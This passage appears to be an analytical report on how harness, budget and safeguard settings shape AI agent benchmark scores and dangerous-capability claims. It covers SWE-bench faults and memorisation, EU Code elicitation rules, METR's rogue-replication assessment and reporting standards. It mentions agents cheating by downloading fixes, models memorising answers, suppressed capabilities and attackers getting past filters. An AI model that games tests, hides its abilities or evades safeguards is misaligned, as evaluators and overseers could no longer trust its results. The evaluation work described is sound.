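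If 13% of outcomes change between runs here as well, chance could produce a gap of about 2.6 points on 731 tasks. Two of the three remaining gaps, at 3.0 and 3.7 points, are a little larger than that, and all three favour OpenAI, so there may be a further cause. CAIS removed the project history and blocked GitHub after finding that agents used them to get the fix, and it stopped attempts after 100 minutes. Either the access restrictions or the time limit could have lowered its scores relative to OpenAI's if OpenAI's conditions were looser.

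The choice of harness also affects how OpenAI's models compare with Anthropic's. CAIS measured 51.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 in Terminus-2, and it gives Anthropic's own score as 51.6%. For Opus 4.6, CAIS measured 56.7%, higher than Anthropic's 53.4%. Opus 4.6 therefore leads GPT-5.4 by 6 points in Terminus-2 but trails it by 4 in the vendors' own figures. CAIS reasonably uses Terminus-2 for its public dashboard to keep the set-up uniform, but OpenAI's models clearly lose more from this choice than Anthropic's do.

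The near-perfect match for Opus 4.5 is less informative than it looks because CAIS describes its own tasks, hardware and time limit in detail but gives only the total score for Anthropic. If Anthropic used a better harness and a shorter time limit, for example, the two differences could have cancelled out. The reproduction of GPT-5.4 nano's score with Codex is better evidence because CAIS deliberately used the vendor's harness.

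### What agreement would prove

If an outside tester reproduces a vendor's score under the same conditions, it is unlikely that the vendor misreported the result or picked a lucky run. The match doesn't show that the benchmark measures programming ability, because both testers use the same tasks and tests, and a model with the same training. A fault in any of these would raise or lower both scores.

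**Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified.** OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 tasks, which is 59.4% of those audited and 16% of the whole benchmark. The audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks, so the true share could be higher.

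The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that require details the task never mentions. In one task from the pylint project, the tests import a function named get_annotation. The bug report doesn't mention that name, so a correct fix that uses a different one fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features the task doesn't describe. A task from the mathematics library sympy describes one bug, but its tests also cover two others that the original programmer fixed at the same time.

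Epoch AI's lower estimate of 5 to 10% came from Brand and Denain, who reviewed 40 tasks that the top five leaderboard entries had all failed and judged 14 invalid. OpenAI's larger review is probably more reliable, though OpenAI isn't neutral because it competes on this benchmark.

OpenAI describes the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human". If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. Yet Vals AI measured 97.0% for Claude Opus 5, or 485 of the 500 tasks, so the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Either OpenAI's description is too strong, or the model got the missing details from somewhere other than the task, perhaps by remembering them from training, looking them up, or guessing them from the project's conventions.

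There is good evidence that models have memorised some SWE-bench tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a new parameter that the task didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that the Django web framework had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. If memorisation explains all 31 successes, it added about 6 points to GPT-5.2's benchmark score.

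OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task from a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and quoted a code comment verbatim. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of both the task and the fix from the task's ID alone. GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them in its questions, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks. The experiment shows that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but it didn't measure how many points this added to their scores.

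OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and its checks found that memorised answers were rarer there. It later audited that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. After agents investigated, a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is faulty and has withdrawn its recommendation.

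Some of these faults can raise scores. Engineers judged that the main problem with 9.4% of the benchmark was tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. This partly explains how the best pass rate on the public tasks, which rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, could exceed the share of tasks that are sound, which is roughly 70%. Weak tests can't fully explain it, because by the engineers' count a model that scored 80.3% passed at least 105 broken tasks, and only about 69 tasks had weak tests as their main problem.

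### Would maintainers accept the patches?

Real projects also hold patches to a higher standard than passing the tests. METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 patches written by five models, without telling them who had written each one. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% approval counts as 50%. The adjusted approval rate was on average 24 points below the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with 35 points below before the adjustment. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been good enough to merge.

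Some rejected patches had real bugs or broke other code, and others were just badly written or ignored the project's conventions. METR does not call this a limit on the models' ability, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can revise a patch after review. METR also thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. This suggests that a product's harness could make patches more useful without changing the score, for example by instructing the model to follow a project's style, which the tests don't check.

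OpenAI's audit found that many of the tests it examined wrongly reject correct solutions. In METR's study, maintainers reviewed patches for 27 tasks where the tests had rejected the model's work, and they found a valid patch for only one. The results may differ because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing and checked whether the tests were fair, while METR looked at particular failed patches, many of which were probably just incorrect. METR's sample is also small enough that the true share of such tasks with a valid patch could be as high as 19%.

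### Where the benchmarks stand now

SWE-bench Verified is no longer much use for comparing the best models. Epoch AI labels it "Flawed", and Vals AI has stopped running it on new models because scores have saturated. The top seven models on Vals AI's final leaderboard are within 2 points of one another. A co-creator of SWE-bench, commenting on kmdupree's Hacker News post *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, agreed that the benchmark is saturated at 93.9% but pointed out that developers whose models score lower still have room to improve. That is true, but an improvement is hard to interpret because models have memorised answers and may also look them up.

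Dan and colleagues' repaired version of SWE-bench Pro may not last long either, since two open-weight models already score above 95% on it.

Newer benchmarks leave more room for scores to improve. The main measure on Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench (2026) is a "tasteful" solve rate. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place at 34.7%. Vals AI had scored the same three models at 95.0%, 97.0% and 96.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The tie on Senior SWE-Bench depends on the settings, because Snorkel AI ran the two Claude models at high effort and GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high.

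## Choosing the configuration behind a risk conclusion

Governments and developers also use agent scores to decide whether a model is dangerous. For example, an assessor worried about attacks on company networks might conclude that a model can break into one (an ability claim), that it can't (a rule-out claim), or that the product on sale is unlikely to lead to a break-in (a deployment claim). These conclusions need evidence from different configurations, so a score that supports one may be useless for the others.

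### What each claim needs

One genuine success, in any harness, is enough to show that a model can do a task, even if it fails in other harnesses. A success isn't genuine if the harness contained the solution, as ARC Prize's program for replaying human moves did, or if the agent cheated. A success with the safeguards off still shows that the model can do the task, but not that a customer could get it to.

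One success also doesn't show how often the model would succeed. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, warns against presenting a single run as proof of reliable capability. Reliability matters more in an attack where the first failure would set off an alarm than in a search for a software flaw, where someone can make many attempts and discard the failures. If each attempt in such a search succeeds 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%.

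A rule-out claim is much harder to support, because the model may have failed only in the harnesses the tester tried. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 would have been a poor basis for one. The tester needs to use the best harness the relevant person could use, set a generous budget, and disable any safeguards that person could get around. The claim also needs a margin for whatever the tester missed.

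It also needs enough attempts. If an agent fails all of n attempts at a task, the highest success rate still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% level, is

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Five straight failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%, and 20 with a rate of up to 14%. It takes about 60 straight failures to bring that upper limit below 5%. The formula accounts only for chance failures with the harness used, not for the higher success rate a better harness might give.

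A deployment claim requires testing the product with its safeguards on, and evidence that they hold when someone tries to defeat them. An ordinary benchmark run doesn't provide that evidence because nobody in it attacks the safeguards. Repeated attempts also make a filter more likely to fail. If it stops 95% of harmful requests and an attacker sends 50 versions of the same request, the chance that at least one gets through is 92%. If the developer closes the account after three attempts, the chance is 14%. Real attempts aren't independent, and attackers can open new accounts, but monitoring may matter as much as the filter's accuracy.

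If a rule-out claim is sound, the deployment claim hardly depends on safeguards. As models improve and developers can no longer rule out an ability, the case for releasing the product depends more and more on safeguards.

### Matching the harness to the actor

"The best harness that the relevant person could use" depends on who that person is.

| Actor | Harness available | Safeguards in the way | What to test |
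|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | The product, or a simple program that calls the API | All the standard ones | The product with default settings |
| Skilled attacker with API access | Anything they can find or build, including attack tools | Refusals and filters that they will try to evade | The best harness with filters off, and separately the safeguards under attack |
| Holder of open weights | Anything available now or later | None that they can't remove | The best harness, after further training to remove refusals |
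| Developer's own staff | Internal tools and unreleased models | Whatever the developer applies internally | The internal set-up |

A test configured for the wrong actor can overstate or understate risk. AISI ran its supply-chain test of GPT-6 Astra with cyber classifiers off, so the result would greatly overstate the risk from ordinary customers. A run in which the model refused many requests would understate what a skilled attacker could do after getting past the filters.

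A skilled attacker may also have more resources than the tester. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes one level of outside threat as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million. That description is meant for protecting model weights from theft, but it is also useful for assessing misuse. AISI's average cyber run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10, so a tenth of that budget would pay for about 10,000 runs, and a tester who spends an afternoon on one harness hasn't matched what such a group could do.

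People who hold a model's weights can also retrain the model to suit a harness. In experiments by Thangarajah and colleagues, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-32B's score in Claude Code by 10 points or more, a gain that testing only the original model would have missed. The developer can't recall downloaded weights, so a rule-out claim for an open model has to allow for every later improvement in harnesses and training methods.

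When the developer's own staff use a model, the danger can arise before release, for example if the model greatly speeds up the company's AI research. Outsiders rarely have the staff's internal tools and often have to rely on what the developer says about them.

### What the rules require

The most detailed requirements on elicitation are in the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The chapter applies to the most advanced models, those that the EU's AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may follow the Code or show in another way that they comply with the Act, and gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can take enforcement action.

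Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires signatories to use "at least state-of-the-art" techniques that minimise under-elicitation. Its examples are adapting the computing budget, rate limits, scaffolding and tools, along with fine-tuning and prompt engineering. Signatories must do at least two things:

- match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the risk scenario
- match the context in which people will use the model, for instance with equivalent scaffolding or tool access

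A developer that sells a coding agent would struggle to meet the second requirement without testing the product's harness or a very similar one. The first can require much more, because an attacker isn't limited to the product. The Code doesn't specify how many harnesses to try.

Under Appendix 3, evaluation teams should also get adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures. They should have the engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that might artificially lower a score. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. A developer whose decision depends on its safeguards must test them under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking, and consider how likely they are to become less effective.

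The Code also requires an "appropriate" safety margin, but doesn't specify its size. Under Measure 4.1, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the margin must account for possible under-elicitation, improvements in capability after the assessment, and safeguards that people get around. Measure 7.2 requires the developer to report the margin and the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and a better harness is an obvious condition to list.

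The choice of harness could weaken these protections in one case. A signatory can skip some requirements, including outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on a set of lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. If both models run in a harness that handicaps only the new one, the new model could wrongly meet that condition. The Code requires a wide allowance for measurement error here, and the model must meet other conditions too, but repeating the comparison in a second harness would still be sensible.

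OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are company frameworks for managing severe risks. A developer that signs the Code must have a similar framework. For the main risks, the framework must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and describe the protections needed at each. Placing a model below a tier is a rule-out claim, so a weak harness could understate the model's capability and lead the developer to apply too few protections.

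The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers report about elicitation with what Appendix 3.2 requires. The reported practices include flexible token limits in cyber tests and, in tests on weapons of mass destruction, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Both reduce under-elicitation, but a developer could do both and still use a poor harness.

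NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is voluntary US guidance on automated benchmarks for language models and agents, and was still a draft when comments closed in March 2026. Princeton University's comment quotes the draft's statement that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". It also lists comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation among the draft's principles for designing a test. Comparability and performance optimisation can conflict, because using the same harness for every model makes scores easier to compare but may keep some models from performing their best.

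*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, offers a way to resolve the conflict. The Network, whose members are nine countries and the EU, recommends always scoring every model the same way but allows prompts and settings to vary when the goal is to find out what a model can do. A poorly suited prompt "tells you little about what that model could do if prompted appropriately". The same argument applies to harnesses, although the Network leaves agent evaluations out of the document's scope and says only that many of its practices apply to them.

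The Network defines the goal of elicitation as reaching the level relevant to the question, which isn't always the maximum. For dangerous capabilities it usually is, and the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends testing models "at the upper limit of their abilities".

### How METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how a tester can use a score to support a claim that a risk can be ruled out. METR considered two dangers: AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, and rogue replication, in which an AI system acquires the resources to run independently of people and avoids being shut down. Both can arise before a public release, so METR assessed what OpenAI might develop over the next six months as well as the model itself. It didn't assess misuse by customers.

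METR began with a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, and then looked for reasons why that might be too low.

| Change to the analysis | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 2 h 42 min |
| Drop seven tasks with apparent faults | 3 h 28 min |
| Count cheating as success | About 3 h 50 min |
| Make both of these changes | About 5 h 15 min |
| Use the Codex harness | Under 1 h |

METR then made a pessimistic forecast by simulating many plausible combinations of the model's current time horizon and the growth rate of OpenAI's models. It started the growth 60 days early, in case OpenAI had been using similarly capable models internally before the release. For each future date, it took the time horizon that only 2.5% of simulations exceeded. For April 2026, this was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured horizon. METR believed that most other reasonable forecasting methods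 would stay below 20 hours.

METR then argued that even a 20-hour time horizon would be too short for either danger. A model with that horizon would still fail at least half the time on software tasks that take an expert longer than 20 hours. In METR's experience, agents also do worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks. A tenfold speed-up would need almost complete automation, because checking an AI's code in detail often takes a researcher more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. Rogue replication would require the agent to work reliably while people were trying to stop it. METR concluded that the risk of an AI takeover from such models was very low, unless progress departed sharply from the trend.

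METR's argument is clear enough to show how much it depends on the harness. A harness that made the horizon 1.5 times as long would raise the pessimistic forecast from 13 hours 25 minutes to about 20 hours. This wouldn't refute METR's conclusion, because METR considers 20 hours below the dangerous level. If the gain were larger, METR would have had to argue that a longer horizon was also safe.

METR thought a better harness was unlikely to change its conclusions much, because Codex and a simple harness with compaction both seemed to do worse than its usual one. That is some reassurance, but two alternatives aren't a thorough search. METR also had only about two weeks, roughly half the 20 business days in the EU Code. Partway through, OpenAI told it that a bug might have affected the model, so METR should ideally rerun its tests.

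METR otherwise relied on OpenAI's statements without verifying them. Besides its assurance about sharing elicitation techniques, OpenAI said it hadn't artificially suppressed relevant capabilities. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR also ran two tasks, a stargazing program and a text adventure game, that it estimated would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The model and an early version of it failed all five attempts at each task. This fits METR's conclusion but adds little support for it, since five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%.

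METR's estimate of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was still below the pessimistic forecast for April. This is only a weak check of the forecast because the estimate was very uncertain and METR had changed its task suite in between.

### A safety margin in months

An invented example shows how a better harness uses up a safety margin. Suppose a tester measures a model's time horizon at 3 hours and believes that the danger begins at 8 hours. Horizons double every four months. If h is the measured horizon, L the danger line, D the doubling time, and k the factor by which the best available harness would lengthen the horizon, then

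time left = D × log₂(L / (k × h))

With k equal to 1, the time left is 4 × log₂(8/3), or about 5.7 months. If a harness exists that makes the horizon 1.5 times as long, the true horizon is 4.5 hours and the time left is about 3.3 months.

| Best harness compared with the tester's | Horizon today | Time until 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No better | 3 hours | 5.7 months |
| 1.5 times | 4.5 hours | 3.3 months |
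| 2 times | 6 hours | 1.7 months |
| 2.67 times | 8 hours | None |

Based on the first estimate, a developer could safely wait five months to retest. But with a harness 1.5 times better, its newest models could cross the risk threshold well before then.

The result also depends on the doubling time, which METR estimates at between 89 days for the trend since 2024 and 196 days for the trend since 2019. Accounting for the better harness reduces the time left from 126 days to 74 under the faster trend and from 277 days to 163 under the slower one, a 41% reduction in both cases.

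The choice of software platform could plausibly change a model's measured time horizon by a factor of 1.5. When METR compared its old and new platforms on the same tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes on the old one and 6.0 on the new one, a ratio of about 1.5. For o3 the ratio was 1.2. But on METR's newer set of tasks, each model's horizon was nearly the same on both platforms.

The factor can be much larger if the tester has only one harness and it suits the model poorly. In METR's rough comparison, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon was at least 2.7 times as long in METR's usual harness as in Codex. A tester who used only Codex could have missed a gain large enough to use up the whole margin in this example.

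The margin also has to cover measurement error, which can be larger than the harness effect. METR's upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its central estimate. If the same ratio applied to the model in the example, its horizon could be 6.8 hours, which leaves a margin of less than a month. The better harness could raise that to about 10 hours, which is past the threshold. Assuming the worst about both is pessimistic, but even a moderate allowance for each leaves little of the original 5.7-month margin.

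Changing the tasks can have a similar effect. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, when METR moved to a new task suite and platform. METR attributes such changes mainly to the tasks and to chance. A tester who had set a narrow margin for GPT-5 would have lost much of it even though the model had not changed.

A forecast risks counting harness improvements twice. If testers' harnesses got better over the years, the measured trend already includes part of that progress. The factor k should therefore cover only the gap between the tester's harness and the best one available today, and the trend can cover later improvements. This works for forecasts about new models. The trend doesn't apply to a model already released, so the tester has to ask whether better harnesses could ever take that model from 3 hours to 8.

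### Objections to looking for the best harness

A rule-out claim is never a proof, because nobody can know that they have found the best harness. Its credibility depends on how much a better harness would have to improve the result to overturn it. A model with a 10-minute time horizon would need a harness that lengthened its horizon 48 times to reach an 8-hour line, and nothing in the evidence on time horizons suggests that this is possible. A model with a 3-hour horizon would need only a 2.67-fold improvement, which is about the size of the gap between METR's harness and Codex. Testers should therefore try more harnesses when a model is closer to the line.

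This also partly answers the objection about cost. A cheap test is enough for a model far below the threshold, and the Code accepts less advanced methods where they can conclusively rule out a risk. The cost is harder to avoid for a model near the threshold. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recognises that outside evaluators often have small budgets, but leaves open which tests they should prioritise.

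Searching for a better harness can also overfit it to the tasks used in the search, so evaluators usually test it on a separate set of tasks. As a starting point, the Network suggests setting aside 2 to 5 tasks for exploration, using 70 to 80% for tuning, and keeping 20 to 30% for the final test.

For time horizons, that split would leave very few long tasks. METR has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and 20 to 30% of them is only 6 to 9. The Network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the number of tasks matters more. It would probably be better to tune on a small development set, as METR does, and keep most of the long tasks for the final measurement.

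How much harm overfitting does depends on the claim. If a tuned harness raises the score only on familiar tasks, the tester overestimates the model. This errs on the side of caution for a rule-out claim, but it makes a claim about ability on new tasks false.

Another difficulty is that harnesses keep improving after the assessment. Retesting can partly address this. A tester can keep a small set of tasks, run new harnesses on it from time to time, and repeat the full assessment if one does much better. The developer can decide in advance how large a gain would trigger a full reassessment and include that threshold among the conditions the EU Code requires it to report. If the new result is worrying, the developer of a closed model can restrict access. An open model needs a larger margin from the start because its developer can't restrict access to weights that people have already downloaded.

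If a tester runs several harnesses and keeps the highest score, that score will also be too high on average, because the top harness probably had a lucky run. The bias is small for a few harnesses. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs, the best of two equally good harnesses scores 1.4 points too high on average, and the best of five scores 2.9 points too high. The tester can remove the bias by running the top harness again and using only the new result.

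The bias becomes much larger if the tester picks the best harness separately for each task. If five harnesses each have a 50% chance of solving any given task, each scores about 50%, but taking the best result on each task gives about 97%. METR did a similar calculation for a hypothetical agent that did as well on each task as the best agent METR had tested. That agent's horizon was about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR used the figure to check that its tasks could measure longer horizons, and noted that no real agent could come close to it with one attempt per task.

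The right figure would be 97% for an attacker who could run all five harnesses and recognise a success, but 50% for an agent with a single chance. The tester should therefore decide how many attempts the actor gets before choosing how to combine the results.

### Why two harnesses are a good minimum

A tester with limited money should run both a simple harness and the vendor's product harness, each with a generous budget, and use the stronger result for any claim that a model lacks a capability. Both are needed because neither kind is reliably better. Using only the simple harness would have led a tester to badly underestimate GPT-6 Astra on puzzle games, and using only the product harness, to underestimate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

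The two harnesses also tend to have different faults, so a single fault is less likely to lower both scores. For example, a simple loop may lose the model's memory, and a product may stop to ask a question that nobody answers. Using both harnesses costs roughly twice as much as using one, but much less than an open-ended search.

Testing with two harnesses isn't enough if both lack something the actor would have. A simple loop and a coding product might both lack a professional hacker's specialised tools, in which case agreement between their scores would be falsely reassuring. For cyber risks, the tester should add those tools to at least one harness, which also seems necessary to meet the EU Code's requirement to match misuse actors.

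If the two results are far apart, the tester should find out why before ruling out a risk. The cause may be an easily repaired fault in the weaker set-up. Otherwise, the model is sensitive to its harness and a third one might raise the score further, so the tester should try more harnesses or use a larger margin.

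## Reporting the configuration so that others can check it

After OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, many people repeated a comparison of its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses, and admits that its own launch coverage left this out. With the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol scores 7.8%. ARC Prize had labelled both of Astra's results, but people repeated the numbers without the labels. It helps to attach the configuration to the score wherever the score appears, as in "62.7% (Standard harness, maximum effort)".

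### What a report has to state

Another tester needs the following details to reproduce a score or dispute it.

| Item | What to state | Wrong conclusion if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact identifier, run dates, reasoning effort | One model is better, when it only ran at higher effort |
| Harness | Name and release number | The model improved, when only the harness did |
| Prompts and tools | Full text, list of tools | The model gives up early, when it expected a user to reply |
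| Context handling | Truncation or compaction, retained reasoning | The model can't plan, when it lost its earlier plans |
| Budgets | Tokens, turns, time, number of answers | The task is too hard, when the agent ran out of tokens |
| Network | What the agent can reach, whether later project history remains | The model can fix the bug, when it downloaded the fix |
| Safeguards | Which ones were on, type of account | The model lacks an ability, when a filter stopped it |
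| Blocked, refused and cheating attempts | Counts and scoring rule | Two models are equally able, when one refused a quarter of the tasks |
| Tasks | Benchmark version, exclusions with reasons | The score covers the whole benchmark, when hard tasks are missing |
| Adapter | Every change to it | The model writes bad patches, when the adapter spoiled them |
| Reruns | Number of runs, interval | A lead is real, when it came from one lucky run |
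| Cost | Total, and prices used | Two harnesses are equally good, when one costs ten times as much |

Some of these details need more precision than testers usually give. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ask for the run date because a provider can reassign an old model name to a new model without announcing it. They also ask for the test container's digest, a code computed from its contents, because someone can reuse a container's name for different contents.

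"Restricted network access" is similarly vague. CAIS blocked five GitHub addresses, while Epoch AI allows no network access. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at one point ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access so that agents could install packages, which also let them reach later versions of the code.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after failing to explain a ten-point gap between two SWE-bench Verified scores for the same model. They rated how fully twelve benchmark papers described their tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. The eight agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 and the four older, non-agent ones 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models or a container digest. A single auditor rated each paper once, and some ratings are debatable. For instance, the original SWE-bench paper got zero for its harness even though it tested models without an agent. The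 audit covers only papers that introduce benchmarks, so it provides little evidence about vendors' launch posts.

### What researchers have proposed

Three groups of researchers agree that a model's name alone doesn't identify what a score measures, but each group wants to add different information to the name.

Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" with a minimum set of fields under each of seven headings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. Under context, for example, a tester gives the window limit, the rules for summarising and retrieving old messages, and any lasting memory. Zhang and colleagues also want testers who compare models to use one disclosed harness throughout, or to run at least two models in each of two harnesses, which can show whether a harness suits one model better than another.

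The card covers the harness thoroughly but has no field for reasoning effort. In their experiment, Zhang and colleagues left the models at their API defaults and listed only a length cap and a timeout. OpenAI's default for GPT-5.1 was no reasoning, so a reader would want to know the default for the GPT-5.4 model they tested.

Gorinova and colleagues ask leaderboards to require that each entry state the model, the harness version, a hash of the environment, and the dataset version. They also ask that each entry include at least one experiment that changes something other than the model. Their proposal would be the easiest to enforce, since a leaderboard can reject an incomplete form. But the required items leave out budgets, network access and reasoning effort, even though they warn that effort can change a result.

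Vats and Golev would rank harness-model pairs instead of models. Alongside the pass rate, they would report tokens per solved task, the number of turns in which the agent neither edits a file nor runs a new command, and a count of each type of failure. This ranking suits buyers, who pay for the whole pair, but it doesn't show whether a good score comes from the model or the harness. The six failure types don't include refusals, which would have to be counted as something else.

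None of these proposals covers the filters that the developer runs behind the API. Omitting them matters little for ranking coding assistants, but a claim that rules out a capability may be unsound without that information.

Gorinova and colleagues respond to the common objection that the extra experiments cost too much. They argue that crediting improvements to the wrong component is worse, and that even a partial breakdown helps. Their argument is convincing for bug-fixing benchmarks, where Zhang and colleagues spent about $216 on all nine of their model-harness combinations. It is less convincing for ARC-AGI-3, where running Astra once in each harness at maximum effort cost $43,430.

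### What ARC Prize, Epoch AI and CAIS publish

ARC Prize reports its two harnesses separately and publishes its configuration files, along with replays of each ARC-AGI-3 game. It also commits to saying when it has left out an effort level, and why. Its main weakness is that it runs each configuration once, so readers can't tell how much the scores vary by chance. Its policy also caps the cost of a run on the semi-private games at $10,000, with no stated exception, yet every Astra run in ARC Prize's results cost over $17,000. Outsiders can spot this conflict only because ARC Prize publishes both the rule and the costs.

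Epoch AI gives its SWE-bench Verified test a version number and a dated change log. Each entry describes a change and its actual or expected effect on scores. In March 2026, for example, Epoch adjusted how newer OpenAI models receive their tools, called the result version 2.0.3, and expected no change to existing scores. These expectations are judgements rather than measurements, but they let readers work out which scores are comparable.

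A similar log would have helped readers of OpenAI's launch post for Astra. According to The Next Web, Fortune compared saved copies of the post and found that five metrics had changed after publication. The ARC-AGI-3 score also rose from 98.6% in the draft for journalists to 99.99% in the live post. That change may be innocent, since ARC Prize measured 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI suggested requiring companies to say what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

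CAIS publishes its uniform Terminus-2 scores along with its hardware, time limits, repairs to the adapter, and transcripts of the cheating that made the repairs necessary. It warns that the official copy of SWE-Bench Pro in the same test framework may lack these repairs, so two testers who name the same benchmark and framework could be running different tests. CAIS also reports that GPT-5 scored 25% higher in Codex, so readers know that a low score for an OpenAI model may reflect a poor fit with Terminus-2.

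### Details that testers can't or shouldn't publish

A tester may record a vendor's product prompt during a run but not be free to publish it. The tester can instead publish a hash of the prompt, a short code computed from its text, so that anyone who records the same prompt can check that it matches. Codex's opening request includes details such as the working directory, which the tester should remove before computing the hash, or it will differ between machines. The hash can't cover text that the vendor's servers add later.

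Confidentiality agreements can also limit a report. ARC Prize signs them with model providers, partly to protect its unpublished games, but says that no sponsor can edit or delay its results. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Either arrangement can produce sound results, but readers should know which one applied.

There are also safety reasons for keeping some details private. A transcript may contain a working attack, and a harness built for breaking into networks could help criminals. Testers can show this material to a few trusted reviewers instead of publishing it. Most items in the table carry no such risk. Knowing that the classifiers were off or that the model refused 12 attempts doesn't help anyone hack, so safety doesn't justify publishing a score without its configuration.

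### When to test again

How quickly a report goes out of date depends on its claim. If a model has completed a task, later updates to the harness don't change that fact. Product scores and rule-out claims are less durable, and several events should lead to a new test:

- **The developer changes the model.** The tester should repeat the whole evaluation, even if the name stays the same.
- **The vendor updates the product harness.** With several releases a week, a full test of each is impractical, so the tester can run a small set of old tasks instead. If 13% of outcomes change between reruns, 50 tasks reveal only changes of about 10 points or more, which is enough to catch a broken release but not a gradual decline. Vendors may also update both parts at once, as OpenAI did when it improved Codex alongside Astra.
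- **Someone finds a much better harness.** Any rule-out claim for the same model needs a new test in that harness.
- **Safeguards change, or someone finds a way around them.** The tester should repeat the product test and any attack on the safeguards.
- **A task turns out to be faulty or its answer leaks.** Saved transcripts may allow rescoring without new runs. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) recommends keeping full logs of each step for this kind of later analysis.

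A rule-out claim should also have an end date, because its safety margin shrinks as harnesses improve even if nobody reports a particular event.

### A specimen report

In this invented example, a tester has run a model called Larch 2 on simulated network intrusions. Ten of the tasks would take an expert more than eight hours and appear as "long" in the table.

| Item | Simple loop | Product harness |
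|---|---|---|
| Model | larch-2-0304, high effort (one level below maximum), 9–20 March 2027 | Same |
| Harness | Tester's own, version 1.4 | Vendor's, release 3.2.17, updates off |
| Prompts and tools | Published in full; shell, file editor, standard attack tools | Vendor's prompt, hash published; the same attack tools added |
| Context handling | Retained reasoning, compaction at 80% of the window | Vendor's compaction, contents unreadable |
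| Budget per attempt | 10 million tokens, one answer, no turn limit | Same |
| Network | Simulated network and local package mirror only | Same |
| Safeguards | Developer's cyber classifiers off, trained refusals remain | Ordinary account, all API filters on, permission layer off |
| Blocked or refused | 2 of 180 attempts, both failed | 27 of 180 attempts, 24 failed; 11 of the 27 on long tasks |
| Cheating | 4 attempts, counted as failures, none on long tasks | 3 attempts, same rule, none on long tasks |
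| Tasks | 60 of 62; two dropped because their servers wouldn't start, one of them long | Same |
| Adapter | Command timeout raised from 2 to 30 minutes before the counted runs | Same |
| Runs | 3 on each task | 3 on each task |
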